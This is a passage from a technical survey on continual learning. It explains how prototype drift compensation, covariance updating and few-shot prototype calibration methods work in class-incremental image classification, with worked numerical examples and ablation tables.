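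| LoRA | 76.5 | 83.4 |
| LoRA with distillation | 84.7 | 84.8 |

The correction helps most where nothing else limits the drift, and adds almost nothing to LoRA with distillation. On cars, it raised the accuracy of plain finetuning from 46.8% to 74.4%, but on CIFAR-100 with LoRA, it lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 87.6%.

In the ablation, accuracy hardly changed when Rao and colleagues cut the ImageNet anchors from 1,024 to 256 or varied how many anchors went into each average. The best temperature depended on the task. ImageNet is a convenient source of anchors here because the extractor had already trained on it and it contains many birds and vehicles. Suitable anchors may be harder to find for medical scans or other unusual images. Anchors also take as much storage as the same number of exemplars, so HopDC is better suited to cases where privacy, rather than memory, prevents keeping old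 images.

### Why errors build up over tasks

In a ten-task sequence, a prototype from the first task goes through nine corrections, and each one starts from the result of the last. Let $e_t=\hat\mu_c^{\,t}-\mu_c^{\,t}$ be the prototype's error after task $t$. With a fitted linear map, suppose the true mean moves to $A_t\mu_c^{\,t-1}+r_t$, where $r_t$ is the part of its movement that the map misses. Then

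$$e_t=A_t\,e_{t-1}-r_t .$$

Each correction maps the old error into the new feature space, where it may shrink or grow, and adds the new error $r_t$. Without old images, the learner cannot measure the total error or reset it. If every correction adds an error of length 0.1 and the map doesn't change lengths, nine errors add up to about 0.3 when their directions are unrelated and 0.9 when they all point the same way.

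For SDC, an error in the prototype's position also changes which current images count as nearby. Suppose the rotation example continues with another 90-degree turn, and the next task's images again start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The true class mean moves from (0, 4) to (−4, 0). SDC starts from its earlier estimate of (3.0, 0.96) and moves it to (2.0, 1.73), so the error grows from 4.27 to 6.25. If it had started from the true mean, the error after the second rotation would have been 4.27. ADC has a similar problem, because it moves current images towards the stored prototype, even if the old class is no longer there.

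Wu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *PTMs-TSCIL*, measured this accumulation on motion-sensor recordings from smartphones. They trained small modules added to a pre-trained time-series network on six tasks of two activities each. After every task, they compared the stored prototypes with class means recomputed from the real data. SDC had the lowest error of all the methods after the second and third tasks, but its error rose sharply from the fourth. After the fifth and sixth, it was higher than with no correction.

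A linear map did better in the later tasks. Wu and colleagues start each map as the identity, train it together with the added modules, and then train it alone with both extractors frozen. Using both stages gave a lower error than using either alone. Part of the benefit comes from the first stage's effect on the extractor. The error was still lower than with the second stage alone when they kept the map's loss in the first stage but retrained the map from scratch afterwards. The loss seems to make the extractor change in ways that a linear map can approximate.

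SDC's results on images show a similar pattern. In Goswami and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100, SDC raised last accuracy from 57.7% to 59.8% with five tasks. With ten tasks, it raised average incremental accuracy from 65.0% to 65.8% but lowered last accuracy from 45.9% to 43.7%. These results are consistent with the correction helping at first and doing harm later, although the ten-task differences are about as large as the variation between class orders.

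Accumulated error is harder to separate from other causes in the older results of Yu and colleagues. On flowers, without a penalty, SDC's gain was 9.5 points after the second task, 14.8 after the third, and only 6.2 after the sixth. Either the prototypes had become less accurate, or the classes had become so hard to separate in the features that better prototypes helped less. On birds, the gain kept growing until the fifth task.

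Magistri and colleagues list the same risk for EFC. Its stored means may end up far from the true means over a long sequence, and because EFC rehearses from the stored means, the errors would also affect training.

### Why unfamiliar old classes are the hardest to correct

Whichever method is used, the current images contain little information about how far prototypes have moved for old classes that do not resemble the current ones.

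SDC's estimate does not show when this happens. In the rotation example, the raw weights of the two images were only 0.011 and 0.0002 because both were far from the prototype. Dividing the weights by their sum removes this information and gives the nearer image 98% of the influence.

The correction can even move a prototype farther from the true mean. Suppose the features have length one, the two current images are again at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an old prototype is at (−1, 0). The 90-degree rotation moves the true mean to (0, −1). With $\sigma=1$, SDC moves the prototype to (−2, −0.46), which increases its distance from the true mean from 1.41 to 2.07.

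A linear map would correct this prototype exactly, but it can fail on others. If the current images were at (1, 0) and (2, 0), they would show how the first feature changes but nothing about the second, so many different maps would fit them perfectly. A map that starts as the identity, as in the method of Wu and colleagues, would never change its treatment of the second feature, because no current image uses it. An old prototype at (0, 4) would stay there while the true mean moved to (−4, 0).

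Real features rarely line up exactly, but the features from a task with a few similar classes can still vary little in many directions. The data then constrain the fitted map least in those directions, and an old class may depend on them. ADC has the same problem when it cannot bring enough images close to a prototype. In HopDC, the distance to the nearest anchor is then large, which increases the error bound.

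The experiments offer some indirect support for this. Yu and colleagues trained networks with the MAS penalty on ten tasks from each of two datasets, one of 100 bird species and the other Caltech-101, which has 101 varied object categories. SDC added 6.4 points on the birds and 1.4 on the objects. Drift measured on new bird species was probably a better estimate of how old species had moved than drift measured on chairs, say, was for aeroplanes. But the object features may also have drifted less, leaving SDC less to correct.

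## Updating covariances as well as means

An NCM head needs only a corrected mean for each old class. A head that uses Mahalanobis distance also stores a covariance matrix for each class. Further training changes the shape of a class's feature distribution as well as its position, so if only the mean is corrected, the head still scales distances by an outdated covariance.

Suppose training changes every feature vector $z$ to $Az+b$. A class mean $\mu$ moves to $A\mu+b$, so an image's deviation from its class mean changes from $z-\mu$ to $A(z-\mu)$. Multiplying each deviation by its own transpose and averaging over the class gives the new covariance:

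$$\Sigma'=A\,\Sigma\,A^\top .$$

For example, an old class has its mean at (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in both features. Training on new classes then multiplies the first feature by 3:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma'=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean stays at (0, 0), so the prototype does not drift. A new class has its mean at (10, 0) and the same covariance as the stretched old class. An image of the old class at (4, 0) is at squared Mahalanobis distance 16/9 ≈ 1.8 from its own class and 36/9 = 4 from the new one, so a head with the updated covariance classifies it correctly. With the old covariance, its squared distance from its own class is 16, and the head assigns it to the new class. Plain NCM would classify it correctly. If the old class is Gaussian, the head misclassifies about 5% of its images with the updated covariance and 25% with the old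 one.

SDC and ADC estimate a shift, which adds the same vector to the features of every image in a class and leaves the class covariance unchanged. Updating the covariance requires a map like the one LDC fits. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) fits a separate matrix $W$ for each old class, using current images altered to resemble that class, and replaces the class covariance $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. A separate matrix can capture how the features of one class stretch, but with 512-dimensional features it has 262,144 entries to estimate.

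A fitted map gives only an approximate covariance. *WiMoT* (2026), a method for recognising activities from Wi-Fi signals, avoids the approximation by freezing the features and training only an affine adapter on top of them. The adapter is then the map, so the formula is exact. But an affine adapter cannot make classes linearly separable if they weren't before.

### How recency bias returns without a trained head

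Old covariances can also bias classification towards recent classes because of their rank, the number of independent directions in which a class's features vary. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ImageNet-100 and stored each class's covariance matrix after the task that introduced it. Matrices from early tasks had lower rank than those from later ones. The features as a whole also varied in more directions after each task, under all three kinds of distillation they tried.

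Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance, so a direction with almost no variance gets a very large weight. Suppose an early class has its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.01, and a recent class has its mean at (4, 0) and variances of 1 and 1. The extractor now uses the second feature more than it did, and an image of the early class lands at (1, 0.5). Its squared distances are

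$$\frac{1^2}{1}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}=26\quad\text{(early class)},\qquad \frac{3^2}{1}+\frac{0.5^2}{1}=9.25\quad\text{(recent class)},$$

so the head picks the recent class, although the image is much closer to the mean of the early one.

Rypeść and colleagues measured this pattern after the last task and found much larger average Mahalanobis distances for classes from early tasks. When they trained a linear head on artificial features drawn from the stored Gaussians, it also gave higher scores to recent classes. No output layer was trained on new images alone, so the bias comes from the stored statistics.

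Mahalanobis distance alone favours widely spread classes, a problem that FeCAM's normalization addresses. Here those classes are also the recent ones. In the example, the log-determinant term of a full Gaussian score would lower the early class's 26 by 4.6, which is not enough to change the prediction. Shrinkage does change it, since adding 0.5 to every variance gives distances of 1.2 for the early class and 6.2 for the recent one. Rypeść and colleagues object that shrinkage distorts the stored distributions and that its errors accumulate over a long sequence, so they try to prevent the loss of rank during training.

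### AdaGauss

AdaGauss stores a mean and a full covariance for each class and classifies by Mahalanobis distance. It adds a linear layer that reduces ResNet-18's 512 features to 64, or to 32 for datasets with few images per class. A covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct entries for 64 features, compared with 131,328 for 512 features, so 500 images per class are enough to estimate one reasonably well.

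From the second task on, the extractor trains with three losses. Cross-entropy separates the new classes. The second loss is a form of distillation that passes the new features through a small trainable network $\phi$, the projector, before comparing them with the old ones:

$$L_{\text{PKD}}=\sum_i\lVert\phi(f_t(x_i))-f_{t-1}(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

This version of feature distillation penalises only changes that $\phi$ cannot undo, whereas the ordinary version penalises any movement of the features. If training rotates the feature space by 90 degrees, for example, $\phi$ can learn to rotate it back, and the penalty is zero. The extractor is therefore freer to change, but the old prototypes may end up far out of place, so the method relies more on correcting them afterwards.

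The third loss keeps the features from collapsing into a few directions. AdaGauss computes the covariance of each training batch and factors it as $LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular (the Cholesky decomposition). With $S$ features and diagonal entries $a_1,\dots,a_S$, the anti-collapse loss is

$$L_{\text{AC}}=-\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\min(a_i,1).$$

The square of $a_i$ is the variance of feature $i$ left after linear prediction from the earlier features. Two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0.44$, for a loss of −0.72. If they are uncorrelated, the loss reaches its minimum of −1. Because of the limit of 1, spreading the features further does not lower the loss. When Rypeść and colleagues raised the limit to 10 or 100, the other losses grew and accuracy fell.

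The loss applies to whole batches of mixed classes, so it doesn't guarantee that each class has a full-rank covariance. In the experiments, however, every class covariance had the full rank of 64 in every task. The largest eigenvalue of the class covariances was about 84 times the smallest, compared with 120,000 times without the loss.

After training, AdaGauss fits a second small network $\psi$, the adapter, which maps the old features of current images to their new ones. Because $\psi$ is not linear, the covariances cannot be updated with $A\Sigma A^\top$, so AdaGauss draws 10,000 points from each old class's Gaussian, passes them through $\psi$, and computes a new mean and covariance from the outputs. This also deals with a weakness of non-linear maps in LDC, where the mapped mean can differ from the mean of the mapped features.

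Sampling makes the Gaussian assumption more important. A linear map moves means and covariances correctly whatever the shape of the class, but a non-linear map can give different results for two classes with the same mean and covariance but different shapes. The mapped points generally don't form a Gaussian, yet AdaGauss stores them as a Gaussian and samples from it again after the next task. The adapter must also be accurate where the old classes lie, although it trains only on new ones.

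On ten-task ImageNet-100, Rypeść and colleagues compared the stored Gaussians with the real features of old classes. EFC's correction, which moves only the means, left the covariance error as large as it was without correction. AdaGauss had about 29% less error than EFC in the means and 39% less in the covariances. Its symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the overall difference between two distributions, was about 72% lower.

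### How much each update contributes

The AdaGauss ablation removes one part at a time. The figures are final accuracies in per cent after ten tasks, with the network trained from scratch.

| Head | Updated statistics | Anti-collapse loss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | means and covariances | yes | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Mahalanobis | means only | yes | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| Mahalanobis | covariances only | yes | 24.6 | 23.9 |
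| Mahalanobis | neither | no | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| Mahalanobis | means and covariances | no, shrinkage instead | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| Mahalanobis, no correlations | means and covariances | yes | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| NCM | means only | yes | 36.4 | 41.5 |

Updating the means matters far more than updating the covariances, because even an accurately shaped covariance is of little use if it is centred on the wrong point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 21.5 points without the mean updates and by 3.2 points without the covariance updates. Replacing the anti-collapse loss with shrinkage lowers accuracy by 5.9 points, so preventing the loss of rank helped more than updating the covariances did.

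With NCM, the network reaches 36.4%, almost ten points below the full method. Part of that gap probably comes from the training, because the anti-collapse loss spreads the features into directions that Mahalanobis distance can down-weight but Euclidean distance cannot. LDC reached 45.4% with NCM on the same split of CIFAR-100, using a network trained without that loss. The ablation therefore doesn't show that using a covariance adds ten points in general.

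In another variant, NCM used the means of mapped samples instead of mapping each old mean directly. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 37.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet-100. Passing a mean directly through a non-linear adapter therefore seems to introduce a small error.

A frozen extractor can still be better when the first task is large. With half of CIFAR-100 in the first task and the rest split across ten more, AdaGauss finished at 55.4%, compared with 59.9% for FeCAM, which freezes its extractor. Rypeść and colleagues had tuned AdaGauss for tasks of equal size and did not retune it. They also note that old classes can come to overlap during training, which updating the classes' Gaussians cannot undo.

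### Keeping class shapes fixed during training

Another approach is to discourage the covariances from changing. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) combines mean-shift compensation, which moves old means by an estimated shift, with covariance calibration. Covariance calibration is a training loss on the new classes and, despite its name, does not update the stored matrices.

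Before training on a task, the method passes the new images through the old network and computes a covariance $\Sigma_c$ for each new class. During training, it takes pairs of images from the same class and measures their Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\sqrt{(f_t(x_i)-f_t(x_j))^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f_t(x_i)-f_t(x_j))} .$$

The loss penalises differences between this distance and the one the old network gives for the same pair. If the features change by a linear map $A$ that preserves all such distances, then $A^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}A=\Sigma_c^{-1}$. Inverting and rearranging gives $A\Sigma_cA^\top=\Sigma_c$. So for linear drift, a loss of zero means the covariance of the new class has not changed.

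The old classes benefit only if their shapes resemble those of the new ones. Suppose the new classes have identity covariance and training rotates the features by 90 degrees. All distances within the new classes stay the same, so the loss is zero. But the rotation swaps the variances of an old class with variances of 9 and 1, so its stored covariance is now wrong.

The method also retrains its head on artificial features drawn from the stored Gaussians, so the head relies on the assumption that real features are Gaussian. The method relies on the covariances changing little in shape, because it has no later step that corrects them.

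### DPCR: moving regression statistics

Ridge regression also depends on statistics that go out of date. In *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) build a ridge head from the usual sums, but keep training the extractor and update the sums after each task. Their method, DPCR, stores each class's mean $\mu_c$ and Gram matrix $G_c$, the sum of $f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top$ over that class's images.

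DPCR trains the extractor with cross-entropy and distillation of its outputs, as in Learning without Forgetting. It then estimates the drift with two projections. The first is a linear map $A_t$ from old to new features, shared by all old classes and fitted to the current images by least squares in one step.

The second projection differs between classes. DPCR decomposes the stored $G_c$ to find the directions that the features of class $c$ span, and collects them as the columns of a matrix $U_c$. After applying the shared map, it projects the result onto those directions:

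$$B_c=U_cU_c^\top A_t,\qquad \hat\mu_c^{\,t}=B_c\,\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1},\qquad \hat G_c^{\,t}=B_c\,\hat G_c^{\,t-1}B_c^\top .$$

He and colleagues argue that a shared map alone pulls all old classes toward the centre of the current features, and that the second projection restores information specific to each class. However, the projection also prevents the estimate from moving a class out of the directions its features spanned before. If the features of an old class all lie on the first axis and training rotates them onto the second, the projection maps them to zero. A class with 500 images can span up to 500 of 512 directions, so the projection may remove very little or a great deal, depending on how far the features have collapsed.

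In the final step, DPCR solves the ridge equation again, using the moved statistics for old classes and exact statistics for new ones. It then scales each class's weight vector to length one, because the projections can change the size of the features and leave the weights on uneven scales.

DPCR stores a separate matrix $G_c$ for each class because it applies a class-specific projection. If it used only the shared map, it could store one sum $G$ over all classes and update it to $A_tGA_t^\top$. With 512 features and 32-bit numbers, each full matrix takes about 1 MB.

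The ablation adds the steps one by one on ten-task CIFAR-100. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Steps | Last accuracy | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge head, old statistics unchanged | 32.17 | 44.89 |
| Shared map added | 40.86 | 55.76 |
| Class-specific projection added | 45.56 | 62.15 |
| Weight normalization added | 51.04 | 64.44 |

Normalization raises last accuracy by 5.5 points, more than the class-specific projection does. It also makes the method much less sensitive to the strength of the ridge penalty. The table doesn't separate the effect of moving the means from that of moving the matrices, so it can't be compared with the AdaGauss ablation.

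He and colleagues also tested the projections without the ridge head, using them to correct prototypes for NCM. With identical extractors, NCM reached 49.2% on ten-task CIFAR-100, compared with 47.4% for LDC and 47.7% for ADC. With twenty tasks, its lead over LDC was only half a point. NCM was still much more accurate on new classes than on old ones, and the ridge head narrowed this gap.

DPCR does not need to assume Gaussian classes, because ridge regression uses only sums and products of features, and a linear map updates both correctly for any distribution. It assumes that the drift is close to linear and that each class's features stay in the directions they occupied before. It gives no bound on how much an error in the map can reduce accuracy.

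### BiCyc: two maps that should undo each other

AdaGauss trains a projector from new features to old ones, discards it, and then trains an adapter in the opposite direction. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk train both maps together with the extractor. Their method, BiCyc, uses an adapter $A$ from old features to new and a distiller $D$ from new to old. For an image with old features $z$ and new features $z'$, the alignment loss is

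$$L_{\text{bi}}=\lVert D(z')-z\rVert^2+\lVert A(z)-\mathrm{sg}(z')\rVert^2 .$$

Here sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats $z'$ as a constant in that term. The first term works like AdaGauss's distillation and limits how the extractor changes. The second trains only $A$ to match the new features, without changing the extractor. Xu and Krawczyk report that accuracy drops sharply if the adapter's gradients reach the extractor.

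A second loss, the cycle loss, penalises the maps if going from one space to the other and back changes the features:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\lVert A(D(z'))-\mathrm{sg}(z')\rVert^2+\lVert D(A(z))-\mathrm{sg}(z)\rVert^2 .$$

After the main training, BiCyc briefly trains $A$ alone. It then moves the old Gaussians by sampling, as AdaGauss does, and classifies by Mahalanobis distance.

The cycle loss addresses a systematic error in fitted maps, which shrink features towards their mean. If a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 under both extractors, and an image's old and new values have a correlation of 0.8, the least-squares prediction of the new value is 0.8 times the old one. The reverse prediction has the same factor, so a round trip multiplies the feature by 0.64. A class variance of 1 also becomes 0.64 after transport, because the prediction omits the variation in the new value that the old value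 doesn't determine. If the true variance is still 1, squared distances to the old class are 56% too large, which again favours new classes.

With both losses, the maps shrink the feature less. With BiCyc's weights of 5 for alignment and 1 for the cycle, and the extractor held fixed, the best factor in this example rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The transported variance rises from 0.64 to 0.77, so the cycle loss restores a little over a third of the lost variance.

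Xu and Krawczyk prove a general version for linear maps. They first whiten both feature spaces, so that the features have the identity matrix as their covariance, and write $\tilde A$ and $\tilde D$ for the maps between the whitened spaces. The expected cycle error for new features is then

$$\lVert\tilde A\tilde D-I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared entries of the difference. If this sum is 0.04, every singular value of $\tilde A\tilde D$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the round trip neither flattens nor greatly stretches any direction.

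The cycle error can be small even when $A$ is wrong. If $A$ doubles every feature and $D$ halves it, the round trip is perfect, but every transported covariance may be four times too large. The alignment loss has to rule this out. The theorem also covers only directions in which the current images vary, and only linear maps, while BiCyc's default maps are two-layer networks.

A second result links errors in the moved statistics to predictions. Let $\delta_c$ be the error in the mean of class $c$, measured in Mahalanobis distance. For an image $x$ and two classes $i$ and $j$, the difference between their Gaussian log-scores changes by at most about

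$$C_\mu(\delta_i+\delta_j)+C_\Sigma\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ are the transported and true covariances and the constants depend on the data. If this is less than the original difference between the scores, the choice between the two classes stays the same.

The proof drops terms that involve squared errors, so it applies only when the errors are small. It also assumes, as every correction based on current data does, that a map with a small error on current images has a small error on old class statistics. The result is better read as a reason to reduce the two losses than as a guarantee for a trained network.

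To check the Gaussian assumption, Xu and Krawczyk used t-SNE to plot the features of the first ten CIFAR-100 classes in two dimensions at four points in the sequence. Each class stayed in roughly one cluster. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts shapes, the plots are better evidence that classes don't split into pieces than that they are Gaussian. FeNeC's small gains from using several clusters per class also suggest that classes don't split.

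The ablation varies the weights of the two losses on CIFAR-100. The figures are last accuracies in per cent.

| Alignment weight | Cycle weight | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.8 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 47.8 | 39.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 50.6 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 47.4 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 47.2 | 38.8 |

The first row is AdaGauss. Alignment contributes more than the cycle loss, which adds 1.2 to 1.3 points on top of it. That gain is close to the variation between runs, although it appears in both sequences. Doubling the alignment weight from 5 to 10 removes almost all of the advantage over AdaGauss. Xu and Krawczyk kept the weights at 5 and 1 for their main results, even though other settings did better here.

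Training $A$ alone at the end raised accuracy by 0.7 points with ten tasks and by 2.6 with twenty. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with a linear head trained on Gaussian samples raised accuracy with ten tasks and lowered it with twenty, by less than a point in each case.

Replacing both two-layer networks in BiCyc with linear maps lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with ten tasks and 4.2 with twenty. Gomez-Villa and colleagues had found a linear map slightly better for updating means. The two results are compatible, because in BiCyc the architecture of $D$ also affects how the extractor trains, and the networks compared differ in size, with 264,256 parameters in each two-layer network and 4,096 in each linear map. Xu and Krawczyk suggest that the real drift differs between regions of feature space in ways a single linear map cannot capture.

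### Why low-variance directions need the most accurate maps

The constants in BiCyc's result hide how much the same error can matter for different classes. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Geometry-Anchored Transport Framework for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, give an explicit bound. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of a class's true covariance, $r$ the distance from the image's features to the true class mean, and $\eta_\mu$ and $\eta_\Sigma$ the largest errors in the moved mean and covariance. If $\eta_\Sigma<\lambda/2$, the squared Mahalanobis distance changes by at most

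$$\frac{2r\,\eta_\mu+\eta_\mu^2}{\lambda}+\frac{2\eta_\Sigma}{\lambda^2}\,(r+\eta_\mu)^2 .$$

With $r=2$, $\eta_\mu=0.1$ and $\eta_\Sigma=0.05$, the bound is 0.85 for $\lambda=1$ and 13.1 for $\lambda=0.2$. Making the narrowest direction five times narrower raises the bound fifteenfold, mostly through the covariance term. This is another reason to use the anti-collapse loss, which keeps the smallest eigenvalues from approaching zero. The prediction is certain to stay correct only if the image's margin exceeds the bound for its own class plus the largest bound among the other classes.

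The method in that paper therefore fits its linear map with errors weighted by the inverse covariance of the new features, so that mistakes in narrow directions count for more. It adds a penalty $\rho\lVert P\rVert^2$ on the size of the map $P$, and the solution satisfies

$$P\,\Sigma_{\text{old}}+\rho\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}P=C ,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ are the covariances of the current images' features under the two extractors, and $C$ is the covariance between new and old features. With $\rho=0$, the equation gives the ordinary least-squares map, and the weighting makes no difference. Its effect comes entirely through the penalty, which shrinks the map less in directions where the new features vary little. A small network then learns whatever the linear map leaves out. Neither of them sends gradients to the extractor. As in BiCyc, a separate distiller restrains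 the extractor by penalising changes that keep it from recovering the old features from the new ones.

Directions in which the current images do not vary at all are a separate difficulty. If they vary only in the first feature, a least-squares map like DPCR's sends the second feature to zero. An old class then has no variance in that direction, and its covariance has no inverse. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, penalise the map's distance from the identity instead of its size:

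$$A=(\tilde Z'\tilde Z^\top+\rho I)(\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top+\rho I)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $\tilde Z$ and $\tilde Z'$ are the old and new features of the current images with their means subtracted. In the unused direction, this formula gives $\rho/\rho=1$, so the old class keeps its variance there. That may be the wrong value, but the covariance stays invertible.

Zhu and colleagues use this map to update each old Gaussian, changing its covariance to $A\Sigma A^\top$, then train a linear head on samples from the updated Gaussians. On ImageNet-100, their final accuracy was more than six points above BiCyc's with both ten and twenty tasks. Their method also limits drift differently while the extractor trains, so the gain cannot be credited to the map alone, but the result shows that a method can do well without a non-linear adapter.

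## Correcting prototypes computed from few examples

Drift compensation assumes that each prototype was correct when the method stored it. If a class has only about five training images, its prototype is wrong from the start, even if the extractor never changes. Corrections for both errors are called "prototype calibration", although one error comes from changes in the extractor and the other from having too few images.

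The usual setting for the second error is few-shot class-incremental learning. On CIFAR-100, a network first trains on 60 base classes with 500 images each. The other 40 classes then arrive in eight tasks of five, with five images per class. Most methods freeze the extractor after the base classes, because it would overfit if trained on so few images. Their features therefore don't drift, so any error in a new prototype comes from the small sample or from features poorly suited to the new class.

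### How sampling error favours well-learned classes

For a class with true mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a prototype averaged from $n$ images has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$, as does the mean of $n$ stored exemplars. This error is 100 times as large with five images as with 500.

This error also adds to the distance between a new class's test images and their own prototype. For a test image of new class $c$, the expected squared distance to the prototype of base class $b$ exceeds the distance to its own prototype by

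$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_b)}{n_b}-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)}{n_c}.$$

*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) derives this margin for equal numbers of images per class, where the last two terms cancel if both classes have the same total variance. With unequal numbers, they don't cancel even if the variances are the same. For example, if both classes have a total variance of 10 and the squared distance between their true means is 4, the margin is 4 with 500 images of each class but falls to 2.02 when the new class has only five.

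Cosine similarity has the same problem for a different reason. Averaging unit-length features cancels out the differences between images, so the mean of many images is short. A mean of five images keeps some of those differences and is longer, and scaling it to length one therefore shrinks its similarity to test images. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own*, show that the prototype keeps a fraction

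$$\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}}$$

of the similarity it would have with unlimited images, where $\rho$ is the average cosine between two images of the class. On aircraft models, $\rho$ was about 0.40, which gives $\kappa=0.88$ for five images. The measured similarity rose from 0.40 with one image to 0.55 with five and 0.61 with twenty.

Their remedy divides each unit-length prototype by $\kappa^\gamma$, which lengthens the prototypes of new classes much more than those of base classes. On the aircraft images, $\gamma=0.5$ raised new-class accuracy from 42.3% to 56.9% and lowered base-class accuracy from 83.2% to 78.0%. Overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.6%. With $\gamma=1$, new-class accuracy reached 68.5%, but base-class accuracy fell to 67.7% and overall accuracy was 68.0%. The correction doesn't change the direction of a prototype, so it can't fix a mean that points the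 wrong way. *Prototype Rectification for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) tries to improve the mean by adding unlabelled images with predicted labels.

Misclassified images of a new class tend to be assigned to base classes that resemble it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Prototype Calibration*, report that after the last task, a plain class-mean head assigned 51% of the new-class images it misclassified to the ten most similar base classes, out of 60. They print identical numbers for CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, so at least one set must be a mistake.

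### TEEN: borrowing from similar base classes

Wang and colleagues propose a correction called TEEN, which moves each new prototype towards the base classes it resembles. It first computes the cosine similarity between the new mean $\mu_n$ and every base prototype $\mu_b$, then turns the similarities into weights with a softmax:

$$w_b=\frac{e^{\tau\cos(\mu_b,\mu_n)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(\mu_j,\mu_n)}},\qquad \tilde\mu_n=\alpha\,\mu_n+(1-\alpha)\sum_b w_b\,\mu_b .$$

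A larger $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most similar base class. TEEN keeps a share $\alpha$ of the original mean and needs no training after the base classes.

Suppose the prototypes of base classes A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the features of a new class's five images average to (0.8, 0.6). The cosines between this average and the two prototypes are 0.8 and 0.6. With $\tau=16$, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04, so the borrowed part is (0.96, 0.04). The table gives directions as angles from A, with B at 90°. A cosine head puts the boundary between two classes halfway between their prototypes.

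| $\alpha$ | New prototype | Its angle | Boundary with A | Boundary with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | (0.80, 0.60) | 37° | 18° | 63° |
| 0.5 | (0.88, 0.32) | 20° | 10° | 55° |
| 0.1 | (0.94, 0.10) | 6° | 3° | 48° |

With $\alpha=0.5$, the classifier no longer mistakes a new-class image at 15° for A. But it now mistakes an image of A at 12° for the new class, and a new-class image at 60° for B.

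These changes happen regardless of where the true mean is. If it is at 25°, the correction reduces the error from 12° to 5°. If it is at 45°, the correction increases the error from 8° to 25°, but the classifier still assigns more images near A to the new class. Higher accuracy on new classes is therefore weak evidence that their means have become more accurate.

The main results show the same trade-off in errors. The baseline is FACT, which reserves room in feature space for future classes while training on the base classes. All figures are percentages after the last task.

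| Dataset | Method | New-class images assigned to base classes | Base-class images assigned to new classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | FACT | 49.3 | 11.8 | 52.1 |
| | TEEN | 36.7 | 18.8 | 52.6 |
| MiniImageNet | FACT | 66.6 | 5.6 | 50.5 |
| | TEEN | 26.4 | 20.0 | 52.1 |

TEEN greatly reduces the bias towards base classes but raises overall accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 on CIFAR-100, so nine tenths of each new prototype comes from other classes. They used 0.5 on the other datasets. Replacing the softmax weights with a plain sum of the most similar base prototypes lowered accuracy sharply. The printed formula for that variant doesn't divide the sum by the number of prototypes, which may explain part of the drop.

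### Borrowing covariances as well

Goswami, Twardowski and van de Weijer (2024), in *Calibrating Higher-Order Statistics for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, extend TEEN to heads that use more than a mean. Five images vary in at most four directions around their average, while the features of their transformer have 768 dimensions. The method reuses TEEN's weights to add the covariances of similar base classes:

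$$\tilde\Sigma_n=\beta\Big(\Sigma_n+\sum_b w_b\,\Sigma_b\Big).$$

FeCAM, which classifies by Mahalanobis distance with one covariance per class, can use the corrected covariance $\tilde\Sigma_n$ directly. For RanPAC's ridge head, the method draws 800 artificial feature vectors per new class from a Gaussian with the corrected mean and covariance, and computes the regression sums from them. The method must store a covariance matrix for every base class.

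The figures are final accuracies in per cent. In the first two columns, the first task contains half the classes, while in the other two, all tasks are the same size. Every class after the first task has five training images.

| Head | Birds, half first | Cars, half first | Cars, equal tasks | CIFAR-100, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCM | 79.4 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| TEEN | 80.2 | 49.8 | 26.5 | 79.4 |
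| FeCAM | 79.4 | 50.4 | 27.1 | 78.4 |
| FeCAM, borrowed statistics | 81.9 | 57.2 | 30.7 | 79.7 |
| RanPAC | 80.0 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
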